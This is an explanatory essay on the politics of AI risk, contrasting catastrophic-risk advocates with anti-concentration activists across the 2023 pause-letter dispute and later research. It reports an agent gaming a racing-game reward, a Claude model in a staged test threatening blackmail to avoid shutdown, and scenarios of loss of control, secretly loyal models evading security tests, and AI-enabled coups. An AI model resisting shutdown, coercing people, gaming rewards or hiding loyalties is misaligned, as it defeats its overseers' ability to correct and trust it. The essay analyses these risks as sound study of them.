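# Catastrophic-Risk Advocates and Anti-Concentration Activists in AI Politics: Shared Demands and Disputes

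## Who are the two movements, and what does each fear?

Two loose political movements oppose the way companies now develop artificial intelligence. Catastrophic-risk advocates fear that AI systems may become so capable that nobody can control them, and that mass death could follow. Anti-concentration activists fear that AI gives a few companies, and the governments that buy from them, power that the public can neither check nor take back. Both movements have grown fast since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Their members lobby the same legislators and protest against the same firms, sometimes side by side. They also quarrel, and some anti-concentration activists accuse catastrophic-risk advocates of doing publicity for the industry.

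"Catastrophic-risk advocates" and "anti-concentration activists" are workable names for the two movements, though few of the people in them would describe themselves with either name. Anti-concentration activists include antitrust lawyers, labor unions, consumer and civil-liberties groups, and residents who do not want a data center (a warehouse full of the computers that run AI) next door. Several organizations fit both names.

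### Training, weights and compute

The AI systems in dispute are neural networks, huge collections of numbers that a computer multiplies and adds to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. To train a network, a developer starts with random numbers, feeds it enormous quantities of text and other data, and lets a program adjust the numbers slightly whenever the output misses the target. The resulting numbers are called the model's weights. Anyone who has a copy of them can run the model on suitable chips and change its behavior with further training. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Others keep them secret and sell access, so that they can still refuse a customer or withdraw the product.

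Training an AI model takes computing power, or compute, which is measured in arithmetic operations or specialized chips. More compute, better algorithms and more data have all improved models, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of a survey by over 100 experts. A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time, so one year's frontier models are ordinary the next. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so legislators often use compute instead. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would cover any system that took more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) operations to train. The sponsors set the threshold high to catch only frontier-class models, according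 to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

Both movements' fears start from two facts about AI models. First, training sets a model's parameters automatically, so engineers can see what goes in and what comes out without knowing why. The *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats*, written by staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, compares the models to black boxes. Second, a frontier model needs so much compute that few firms can afford to train one.

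### The catastrophic-risk advocates

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two associates founded MIRI, the oldest of these groups, in 2000 under another name, to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky soon decided that nobody knew how to give such a machine goals compatible with human ones, which researchers call the alignment problem, and the institute turned to research on it. By its own account, that research has failed to head off the danger. Since 2023 MIRI has put much of its effort into warning the public, and it wants all AI development to stop until someone solves alignment. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Two months later their colleagues released a model treaty against building superintelligence, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) condenses.

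The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit led by the researcher Dan Hendrycks, keeps closer to the scientific mainstream. Its staff publish research, train newcomers to the field and advocate safety standards. It is best known for a one-sentence 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 700 researchers and public figures signed it, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to the center's *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*.

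The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was founded in 2014 and uses a wider range of methods. According to *Our mission*, it lobbies, makes research grants and brings rival parties together. It is also the movement's main author of open letters, including the March 2023 call for a six-month pause that started the first serious dispute with anti-concentration activists. It now wants a moratorium of at least 15 years on superintelligence.

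PauseAI is the protest wing of the catastrophic-risk movement. According to its *About Us* page, Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold to found it in Utrecht in May 2023, and it first protested outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. A year later, volunteers demonstrated in thirteen countries. PauseAI wants a worldwide halt to frontier development until developers can prove it safe and keep it under democratic control. The movement is small but growing. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, the British chapter reports that attendance at its protests has doubled about every seven months, on a budget of around £100,000 a year.

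Sneha Revanur started Encode in 2020, when she was 15. Its small staff draft and lobby for state laws on frontier AI, including those that California, New York and Illinois have passed. Encode also brings together unlikely allies, such as bereaved mothers and Hollywood actors, to defend those laws against federal attempts to override them.

The disaster these groups fear begins with an ordinary engineering problem. A developer can train a system only toward something measurable, and the measure is rarely quite what the developer wants. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) describes an AI agent trained on a computer racing game. Researchers rewarded it for points, and it learned to go in circles collecting them instead of finishing the race, a harmless case of misalignment.

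The same flaw becomes dangerous as a system becomes more capable. The system works out intermediate steps toward its goal, and some steps help with almost any goal, such as getting resources, controlling its surroundings and staying switched on. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio regards survival as the most dangerous of these subgoals. Even without fear or malice, a system has a reason to prevent its own shutdown if being shut down would stop it from finishing its task. Testers at Anthropic saw a small instance of this in 2025, when a Claude model in a staged scenario sometimes threatened to reveal a researcher's affair if he switched it off.

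If companies set such systems to work on building better ones, each generation would help design the next, and progress would outrun human supervision. The result would be superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. People who noticed a wrong goal at that point could no longer correct it or turn the system off, which advocates call loss of control. MIRI thinks extinction would then follow as a side effect. Its paper *The problem* (2025) argues that most goals a superintelligence might have would be very bad for people, since most of the worlds it might try to create could not sustain human life. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* argues that nobody would stop in time because companies and countries are in a race that each wants to win.

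The evidence gets weaker along this chain. Experimenters have observed misplaced goals and resistance to shutdown, but the final steps are an argument about systems that do not exist yet. Even people who accept the earlier steps disagree about how much weight to give that argument. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments act aggressively and soon. The Brookings commentary of July 2025 accepts the mechanism but treats it as a problem for later, because AI agents were then nowhere near doing AI research. That judgment has held up poorly, and the mechanism never depended on it. Some in the movement also worry about people misusing AI. The Center for AI Safety teaches its students about malicious use, and Encode's list of dangers begins with bioweapons.

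### The anti-concentration activists

The AI Now Institute, a research group that started in 2017, supplies much of this movement's theory. It publishes reports, advises officials and takes no money from corporations, according to AI Now. It has lately turned to public events too, and in October 2026 it and the media group More Perfect Union hosted a People's AI Assembly in New York, where Mayor Zohran Mamdani argued that the rapid spread of AI is not inevitable. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) has a similar purpose. Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's Ethical AI team, launched it a year after Google forced her out, according to DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021). Its researchers work with the communities they study. DAIR helped data workers in Kenya, who label the examples that AI systems learn from, start their own association, and it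 produces a podcast that mocks AI hype.

Two Washington organizations come from older traditions. The Open Markets Institute campaigns against monopoly in every industry, from farming to pharmaceuticals, through journalism, testimony and court briefs. Its recent work, listed in *Our Work*, includes a brief accusing AI companies of breaking copyright law to gain an edge over competitors who obey it. Public Citizen has advocated for consumers since 1971. It lobbies Congress, petitions regulators and sues the government, and it reports a million members and supporters in *About Us*.

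Food & Water Watch came to AI through concerns about electricity and water. In June 2026 it organized a letter from more than 520 organizations asking Congress for a national halt to new large data centers. The signers complained mostly about pollution, water and power bills, and added lost jobs and "economic concentration" at the end (Food & Water Watch, *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). Food & Water Watch's policy director, Jim Walsh, ties these complaints to concentration more firmly in Truthout's *As Towns and Cities Fight Off Data Centers, Calls Grow*, describing a few rich companies that exploit shared resources and push the costs onto the public.

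Unions fight over the workplace through strikes and contracts. Their model case is the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, whose demands included limits on AI. *Your boss wants AI to replace you*, an AI Now Institute column on the strike, links the dispute to the few firms whose resources the AI industry depends on.

The movement also has a right wing, and Hawley is its best-known voice in Congress. He uses hearings, bills and speeches to raise concerns about jobs, children and self-government. In *Hawley Op-Ed* (2026), he accuses the technology companies of wanting "technocratic oligarchy". He opens with Festus, Missouri, where voters threw out every incumbent up for reelection after the council approved a $6 billion data center. *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (Brookings, 2026) sets his warnings about concentrated capital and political power beside very similar ones from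 the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren.

These activists describe a harm that people do to other people, and its corporate form is the more familiar. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* (2025) traces it to about 2012, when it became clear that more data and computing could greatly improve existing algorithms. Firms that already had both pulled ahead, and newcomers had to rely on them. Microsoft backed OpenAI, and Amazon and Google backed Anthropic. Employers, banks and public agencies use the resulting systems to sort job applicants, borrowers and suspects. The people being sorted often do not know that a machine was involved and cannot examine its reasoning or appeal. Executives can blame the software for decisions they chose to automate, and nobody answers for the mistakes. The industry also uses its profits to influence the rules. Leading the Future, a political fund that AI investors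 set up to elect friendly candidates, began with $140 million, according to Brookings.

With state power, the fear is instead that officials will escape accountability, with companies as their suppliers. AI Now's examples are immigration enforcement, where AI tools enter a system already prone to abuse, and the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive, DOGE, in which officials dismantled agencies and gathered citizens' data in the name of efficiency. Breaking up Google would not remove this danger, because many small competing vendors could also equip a surveillance state. Some activists address both corporate and state power. Branch (2025), testifying to a House committee for Public Citizen, described the group's work as holding both to account. Hawley and the data-center campaigners talk almost entirely about companies, which makes it easier for them to ask the government to take charge.

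The two accounts of harm differ most in how capable AI has to be. Loss of control requires systems more capable than people. AI Now says its argument holds whether or not AI works well, since a large employer can do plenty of damage with a bad hiring filter. The institute's staff are accordingly impatient with talk of extinction. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, called it "fear-mongering" in September 2026, and AI Now records that its researcher Boyan Milanov argued the same month that such talk is good for big business. MIRI's leaders expect catastrophe if "anyone, anywhere" builds superintelligence with present methods, so on their view a public agency or a well-run cooperative would do no better than a monopolist.

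### People and groups who fit both names

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is the clearest example of a group that holds both fears. Its *Our Position on AI* (2024) opposes loss of control and "extreme power concentration" under separate headings, and distinguishes governments that use AI for surveillance from corporations that build near-monopolies. FLI has also offered up to $5 million in grants for work against concentrated power. But it belongs among the catastrophic-risk advocates because its most insistent demand is a long moratorium on superintelligence.

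Encode took up anti-concentration concerns first and catastrophic risk later. According to Encode Justice (the group's earlier name), Revanur's first campaign opposed a California ballot measure that would have expanded the use of biased algorithms in the justice system, a typical anti-concentration cause. The group later called the choice between present harms and future threats a "false choice". By May 2026 Revanur was worried about both together. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, she predicted that the executive branch would recognize the power of AI before Congress or the courts did, and wondered whom she would trust to be president when superintelligence arrives.

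Hawley moved in the other direction, having made his name in AI politics by attacking the power of technology companies. In a 2025 speech (his Senate office's *ICYMI*, 2025), he complained that AI entrenches people who are already the most powerful in the world. Yet parts of the bill he wrote with Blumenthal that same month read like a catastrophic-risk advocate's draft. Its definition of an "adverse AI incident" covers loss of control and AI systems that deceive their operators, as well as significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets. Developers would have to give the Department of Energy their model weights on request, and officials there would draw up options for managing superintelligence, including nationalization. A MIRI researcher wrote in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) that the bill looked great apart from a handful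 of small problems.

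## Why did they fall out over the 2023 pause letter?

In the spring of 2023, anti-concentration activists publicly attacked catastrophic-risk advocates over an open letter. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most capable model, in mid-March. Two weeks later, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on every AI lab to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months. It said governments should impose a pause if the labs did not act quickly. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit.

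FLI also wanted a dedicated regulator, official tracking of large pools of compute, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm that AI causes, and public institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption. It wrote that decisions of this size "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". An anti-concentration group could have written much of this.

The first organized rebuttal came from researchers whose work FLI had cited. In 2021 four of them had published "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the harms of language models, which they compared to parrots because the models string words together without understanding them. DAIR published their reply to the letter on March 31. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with FLI about watermarks and unelected tech leaders, but thought "fearmongering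 and AI hype" had overshadowed the sensible parts of the letter. They blamed longtermism, a philosophy that gives great moral weight to people who may live in the far future, and so to preventing extinction. Meanwhile, they argued, companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data, synthetic media was spreading, and a few people were gathering power. They wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and to hold them accountable for their products' output.

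Gebru and colleagues also wrote that FLI had addressed none of these ongoing harms. This was too strong, since FLI had asked whether machines should "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth". But it did not address data workers, ownership of the training data, or monopoly. The two sides also disagreed about the companies. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), the Future of Life Institute explained that it thought the labs would privately like a pause but that competition kept them from taking one. Gebru and colleagues thought the companies were freely making choices for profit.

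The letter's citation of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" caused bad feeling. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quoted Margaret Mitchell, one of the paper's four authors, who said the letter's priorities benefited FLI's supporters. Elon Musk had signed the letter, and the Musk Foundation was a major FLI donor. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, replied that citing someone implies only that they endorse the sentence that cites them. That defense doesn't work here because the sentence was about "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence", which Mitchell and her co-authors denied existed.

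Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher cited in the letter, also objected. She had argued that present-day AI could already worsen the risk of nuclear war or climate disaster by influencing people's decisions, even without human-level intelligence. So one can take catastrophe seriously and still think FLI focused on the wrong source of it.

Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, thought the letter missed some of the industry's main problems. She said that Google and Microsoft were poised to dominate the American market, that companies were overhyping their products, and that a focus on hypothetical risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now".

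FLI answered its critics on March 31, the day the "Stochastic Parrots" authors published their reply to the letter. It listed discrimination, lost jobs and "the concentration of economic power" among its concerns, and pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act.

### From the Senate to Bletchley Park

AI companies joined the argument in May, and it got worse. On May 16 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate subcommittee that Blumenthal chaired. He proposed an American or global agency to license the most powerful AI systems, according to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023). Two weeks later, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction. Altman and his counterparts at Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, but leaders from Meta had not, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement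 Press Release* (2023). Unlike FLI's letter, which would have interrupted these executives' work, the May statement required nothing of them.

The British government then invited ministers and AI companies to an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2. Two days before it opened, more than 100 organizations, including the British and American trade union federations, Amnesty International and AI Now, wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They called the summit "a closed door event", preoccupied with speculation about existential risk from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, also gives their examples of present harm, such as an algorithm that fires someone or a lender that judges applicants by their postcode. They argued that dealing with present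 dangers would lay the groundwork for managing future ones.

A week before the summit, Encode Justice and FLI published a joint letter meant to cover both kinds of harm. The policy in its title was licensing, which made many critics suspicious of Altman.

By then the critics had made three accusations, often together: that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, that it advertises the companies' products, and that it lets the companies write their own rules. Each needs to be tested separately, because any one could be true without the others.

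### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

*Nature*'s editors made the same charge in June 2023, urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply, quotes their claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". For some time, neither side produced much evidence.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, then tested how such talk affects ordinary readers. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments they ran in 2024 with 10,800 people, after registering their hypotheses in advance. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence.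 Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. If the distraction charge is right, people who have just read about extinction should care less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group. The adjusted P value corrects for the number of comparisons made, and a value below 0.05 conventionally counts as statistically significant.

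| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (P below 0.01) | | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | | +0.36 (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | | −0.42 (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |

Only one result supports the critics. In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less, but the difference just missed statistical significance. It did not recur in the larger third study, where participants also rated immediate harms as likelier than existential ones whichever headlines they had seen. So reading about extinction does not seem to displace concern about immediate harms.

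However, participants read five headlines once and answered questions in the same sitting, so the experiment cannot show what a year of front pages does. More important, Myers West was complaining about demands on regulators' limited time, not about what the public felt. A committee that holds a hearing on superintelligence may not get around to one on hiring software, and a foundation can spend a grant only once. Surveys of the public cannot measure these tradeoffs. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay from the safety side, treats the experiment as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

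The evidence on officials and funders is patchier and mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, which he issued on the same day as the Bletchley protest letter, covered bias, fraud, privacy and workers' rights as well as the dangers of very powerful models. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, after a spring of headlines about extinction. But foundations plan grants long in advance, and nobody knows what they would have given otherwise. The critics' best example is the Bletchley summit, where three of the four discussions of risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances or loss of control. The organizers said that other bodies were already handling bias and misinformation. That may have been true, but it left unions and civil-rights groups little reason to be there. Talk of extinction probably did crowd out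 other subjects at the two-day summit, but signs of crowding out are much harder to find in American policy as a whole.

### Does it advertise the companies' products?

In Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*, DAIR's Dylan Baker said of the May statement, "Don't be fooled: it's self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm." The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff thought the executives were bluffing, like a man in a bar who shouts "hold me back!" Such a bluff would imply that a product dangerous enough to end the world is also good enough to buy.

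This makes little sense as an account of FLI's letter, since FLI wanted to stop the products' successors. It fits the May statement better, because executives got to call their technology world-changing without giving anything up. But people with nothing to sell also signed, including academics who study pandemics and nuclear weapons. Hendrycks, whose center had organized the statement, described it as a "coming out" for industry people who had kept their fears private. Outsiders can't know what Altman privately believed, and Rushkoff himself allowed that most of the signers meant well.

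The effect of extinction warnings matters more than the motive behind them, and the Zurich experiments modestly support the critics' claim that such warnings make AI look more powerful. Extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point in both studies that used a five-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi did not test whether such warnings help sell subscriptions.

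Gebru and colleagues had a different complaint about hype. They said FLI's description of the technology was false. FLI had written that AI systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks", and conceded in its replies that it might be wrong about where this was heading. FLI's description has held up better than the criticism of it. One sign is a 2026 academic study of this dispute, in which two researchers had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, read more than 3,500 papers and judge how each treated the opposing camp. That work would once have taken a team of graduate students months.

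The critics' other objection to hype was that talk of "digital minds" makes the software sound responsible for what its makers decide. More capable systems do not weaken this objection and may strengthen it, because a company can more easily blame a capable system for its own decisions.

### Does it let the companies write the rules?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the agency that regulates it, or of the rules that agency writes. Critics could easily argue that Altman's licensing proposal might lead to this. Getting a license takes money and lawyers, which OpenAI could easily afford but a start-up or a university might not. Officials would also need advice on which models are dangerous, and many of the people best able to give it work for the applicants. The agency could end up protecting the largest firms from competition in the name of safety. Quartz's *The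 executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* made the milder point at the time that a company that expects regulation might as well welcome it and help shape it.

FLI was open to the same suspicion. It wanted labs to develop the safety protocols jointly with independent experts, and developers to work with policymakers on new institutions. Outside auditors would check the results, but the industry would have taken part from the start. Gebru and colleagues proposed no such role for the companies in drafting the rules.

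The predicted capture did not happen, because Congress never created the agency. By May 2025 Altman was back in the Senate asking for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", and Fortune (2025) called the testimony "worlds away" from his earlier appearance. Critics can reasonably say that this shows how little the 2023 offer was worth. But it also counts against their theory that he wanted licensing to lock out rivals, since he would then have had good reason to keep asking for it. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI wanted strict rules when they looked inevitable and loose ones when they didn't. A company like that will try to influence any proposed rules, including the transparency requirements that anti-concentration activists prefer.

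Catastrophic-risk advocates have never fully answered the charge of regulatory capture, because their plans need a strong regulator and a strong regulator is worth capturing. They reply that the alternative is no regulator. Critics raised the charge again in 2026, when the AI companies themselves began to propose slowing down.

The six months called for in the letter ended without a pause. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) claimed other results, including a stronger draft of the European law, congressional hearings and emergency meetings at the White House. By then more than 30,000 people had signed the letter.

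### Two research communities that seldom meet

A similar dispute exists among academics. Researchers in "AI safety" mostly study how to keep capable systems under control, while those in "AI ethics" study fairness, accountability and harm to particular groups of people. The two political movements are distinct from these fields but draw many of their ideas and some of their leaders from them.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together. From about 102,000 papers presented at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within one community. Chains of five or fewer co-authorship links connected 16.9% of pairs of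 one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the labels at random.

They also concluded that contact between the fields depends on a handful of people, since the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the two sides. But with random labels the same 1% lay on 52.9% of the paths, so most of the effect comes from the general structure of academic networks. By their own classification, 2,328 of the 4,564 repeat authors used terms from both fields. Co-authorship data also leave out people who read and cite each other without writing together.

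In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers, about half on AI ethics and half on AI safety, and used GPT-6 Luna to score how seriously each paper dealt with the other field's ideas and how far it combined them with its own. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Of the remaining 163, 72 put the two sets of concerns side by side without really joining them, 59 tried to build something common, and 32 rejected the other field's approach outright. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other approach (1.48% against 0.34%), but the open hostility of 2023 appeared in less than 1% of all the papers.

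These proportions need careful interpretation. A paper on bias in mortgage lending has no particular reason to discuss rogue superintelligence, and calling it disengaged makes ordinary specialization sound like a snub. The scoring is also uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand and at first agreed only moderately with the model. Agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores.

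Their list of shared problems is more useful than the percentages. Both fields worry that nobody can explain why a model produces a given output, that benchmarks do not measure what their makers claim, and that governments lack the means to oversee developers. On governance, ethics researchers mostly ask who is accountable when something goes wrong, while safety researchers ask whether the system will work reliably. The fields overlap most directly on value alignment. Some authors use safety researchers' training methods to explore whose values a system should follow, while others doubt that people's conflicting values can be reduced to a single target. Papers from both sides that discuss the race between developers largely agree that competition undermines safety and differ mainly over whether cooperation could be enforced.

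Some of the distance between the two sides has more to do with researchers' training than with their views on extinction. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers across safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Those with technical backgrounds tended to value research with human subjects less and worked across disciplines less often. The study recruited mostly through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics together, so researchers who keep to their own side are probably underrepresented.

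## Are loss of control and concentrated power separate dangers?

In 2023 the two movements mostly argued about whether loss of control or concentrated power deserved attention. Either danger can occur without the other. A dictator whose AI systems obey every order has concentrated power with no loss of control. If a system escapes from one of thirty evenly matched companies, people lose control although nobody had gathered much power beforehand. But several writers have since argued that one danger can lead to the other, because AI could make rulers and companies less dependent on the cooperation of ordinary people.

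### How a small group could seize power

A coup normally takes a lot of people. The plotters need soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to carry out orders, and any of them can refuse. Soviet hard-liners failed in August 1991 partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a leader seize power without the cooperation of soldiers and officials, even in an established democracy. Most directly, a head of government could replace them with AI systems that answer only to him. He need not plan a coup from the start. An army might buy autonomous weapons because they work, and a ministry might automate its paperwork to save money. After enough of these changes, there might be nobody left to refuse an illegal order, unless developers had trained the AI systems to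 do so.

The head of an AI company could secretly train a model to be loyal to him. Since nobody can read a model's goals from its weights, it might pass the army's security tests and act on its hidden loyalty only after the army had installed it. Or a few insiders, at a company or in government, might keep the best model for themselves. If it were far better than people at hacking, weapons design, strategy and persuasion, they could use it to build up their power until they were able to stage a coup.

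All of this requires AI that does what someone tells it, so progress on alignment could make coups easier. That is awkward for catastrophic-risk advocates, since the obedience that would prevent loss of control is also what a plotter needs. But a plotter would also raise the risk of losing control, because he would have to arm AI systems, free them from supervision, and get rid of the people who might interfere. A misaligned system could most easily take power for itself under those conditions.

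Some precautions work against both dangers. An auditor searching a model for secret loyalty to its maker would use much the same methods as one searching for an unintended goal. Davidson and colleagues also recommended that developers share their best models with several outside parties and that governments buy critical systems from several independent suppliers.

Nobody has tried such a coup, so the case for worrying rests on reasoning about future systems. If AI could replace only half an army, the plotters would still depend on the other half, but they would have fewer people to win over. The danger would therefore grow well before AI could replace the whole army.

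### How people could lose influence without a coup

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a loss of control in which nobody seizes power. They argue that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because of voting, strikes and boycotts, but more because institutions cannot run without people. In the United States, household spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labor's share of GDP has stayed around 60% for over a century. A shopper can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas worked for money, and because the shopper earned money by working too.

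If AI could do nearly all mental work better and more cheaply than people, employers would spend less on wages, households would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to make what households want. Unions would lose their leverage because employers would have a substitute for workers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would no longer depend on its citizens' earnings, so it would have less reason to represent them. Oil states are a rough precedent. Many political scientists think governments with oil money answer less to their citizens, although Norway, already a democracy when it found oil, has stayed one.

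Few managers could resist the trend alone. A company that insisted on close human oversight would be slower than rivals that let AI decide, and might go out of business. Voters could ask the state to step in, but by then the companies replacing workers would have more money to spend on influencing politicians and the public. People might also stop training for work they expected machines to take over, which would speed up the change.

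In the milder version of the outcome, people live on dividends or state payments, perhaps richer than today but with little say over what the economy produces. In the worse version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction, even if no AI system rebelled.

Much of this resembles what anti-concentration activists argue, especially the part about companies turning money into political influence and influence back into money. But Kulveit and colleagues think a great deal of power might pass to the AI systems themselves, because they would work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise. They also conclude that aligning each model with its developer's intentions would not be enough, because even a perfectly obedient model would help its company do without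 workers.

The argument depends heavily on AI replacing nearly all human labor. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved on to others. Kulveit and colleagues reply that a calculator still needed someone to decide what to calculate, whereas AI systems increasingly make that decision too. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such slow scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as a shared assumption. If progress stalled, these scenarios would stop partway.

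Another objection is that people would still have their votes when their share of income began to fall. Governments introduced pensions and unemployment insurance in response to smaller shocks, and they could tax AI profits early, while workers still mattered to them. Corporate lobbying would make that harder but not impossible. Kulveit and colleagues offer some proposals for slowing the process and admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

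### Power that companies already have

AI Now's complaint about the power a few companies already hold does not depend on any forecast about superintelligence. In its announcement of *Artificial Power*, which the Social Science Research Council reposted, the institute wrote that AI "isn't just being used by us, it's being used on us".

Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *Artificial Power*, also argue that the industry's favorite stories hide this power. One story is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, will soon arrive and solve everything. Another is that the country must win a race against its rivals and that the technology is inevitable. According to Digital Government Hub's summary, *Artificial Power* argues that these stories obscure both market concentration and the harm AI already does in workplaces and public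 services.

If AI progress stopped tomorrow, a coup by robot army would become unlikely, and so would gradual disempowerment in its full form. Most of the harms that AI Now describes would continue. Because those harms are already happening, its thesis is easier to test than the other two. Investigators can look up market shares, government contracts and cases of wrongly refused benefits. But a rule suited to a bad hiring filter would do little about a system that could replace the whole workforce.

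The remedies can also conflict. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition forces companies to remove people from decisions. Breaking up a dominant company would reduce its political influence, but its successors might come under more pressure to automate, whereas a monopolist with little competition could keep people in charge. Industry-wide union contracts, or laws against automated firing, would avoid this problem because no company could gain an advantage by ignoring them.

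### Are few developers safer than many?

The two fears conflict most plainly over how many companies should build frontier AI. People who mainly fear an accident have a reason to want few developers, while those who mainly fear a tyrant have a reason to want many.

Invented numbers can illustrate the argument for having few AI developers. Suppose each developer has a 1% chance of causing a disaster over some period, independently of the others. The chance that three developers all avoid disaster is 0.99³, or about 97%, which leaves a 3% chance of at least one disaster. With thirty developers, the chance that all avoid it is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%, which leaves a 26% chance of at least one.

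The case for having many AI developers concerns what developers might do deliberately. Three chief executives can reach an agreement over dinner, and a president could send agents to three headquarters in one morning. A plot among thirty companies would require trust between 435 pairs of companies, compared with three pairs if there were only three companies. Any one of the thirty could expose the plot or sell the public a product that the others had agreed to withhold.

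The 26% is unreliable because it depends on assumptions that do not hold in practice. The table, whose numbers are also invented, shows the chance of at least one disaster under different assumptions.

| Assumption | 3 developers | 30 developers |
|---|---|---|
| Each has an independent 1% chance | 3% | 26% |
| All share one flaw, so they all fail (1% chance) or none does | 1% | 1% |
| Only three can build a dangerous model | 3% | 3% |
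| Competition among thirty raises each one's chance to 3% | 3% | 60% |

Real developers are not independent. They use similar training methods and hire one another's staff, so a flaw in a common technique could affect all of them at once. They also differ in caution and ability. Few of the thirty could afford a frontier model, and a single reckless developer might account for most of the danger. Caution changes with the number of rivals, since a company that expects to lose its lead has less time for testing. Developers are hard to count, because anyone who downloads a model with open weights can keep training it. The sum also leaves out the possibility that careful developers could use their systems to contain somebody else's.

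*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note from the Oxford research group Forethought, examines the extreme case of merging all Western work on AGI into one project. According to the note, a merger would probably reduce racing between Western companies, but the gain would likely be smaller than the simple argument implies. Teams inside one project can race each other, and regulation could slow several companies without merging them. Competitors also scrutinize one another and sometimes try to look more responsible.

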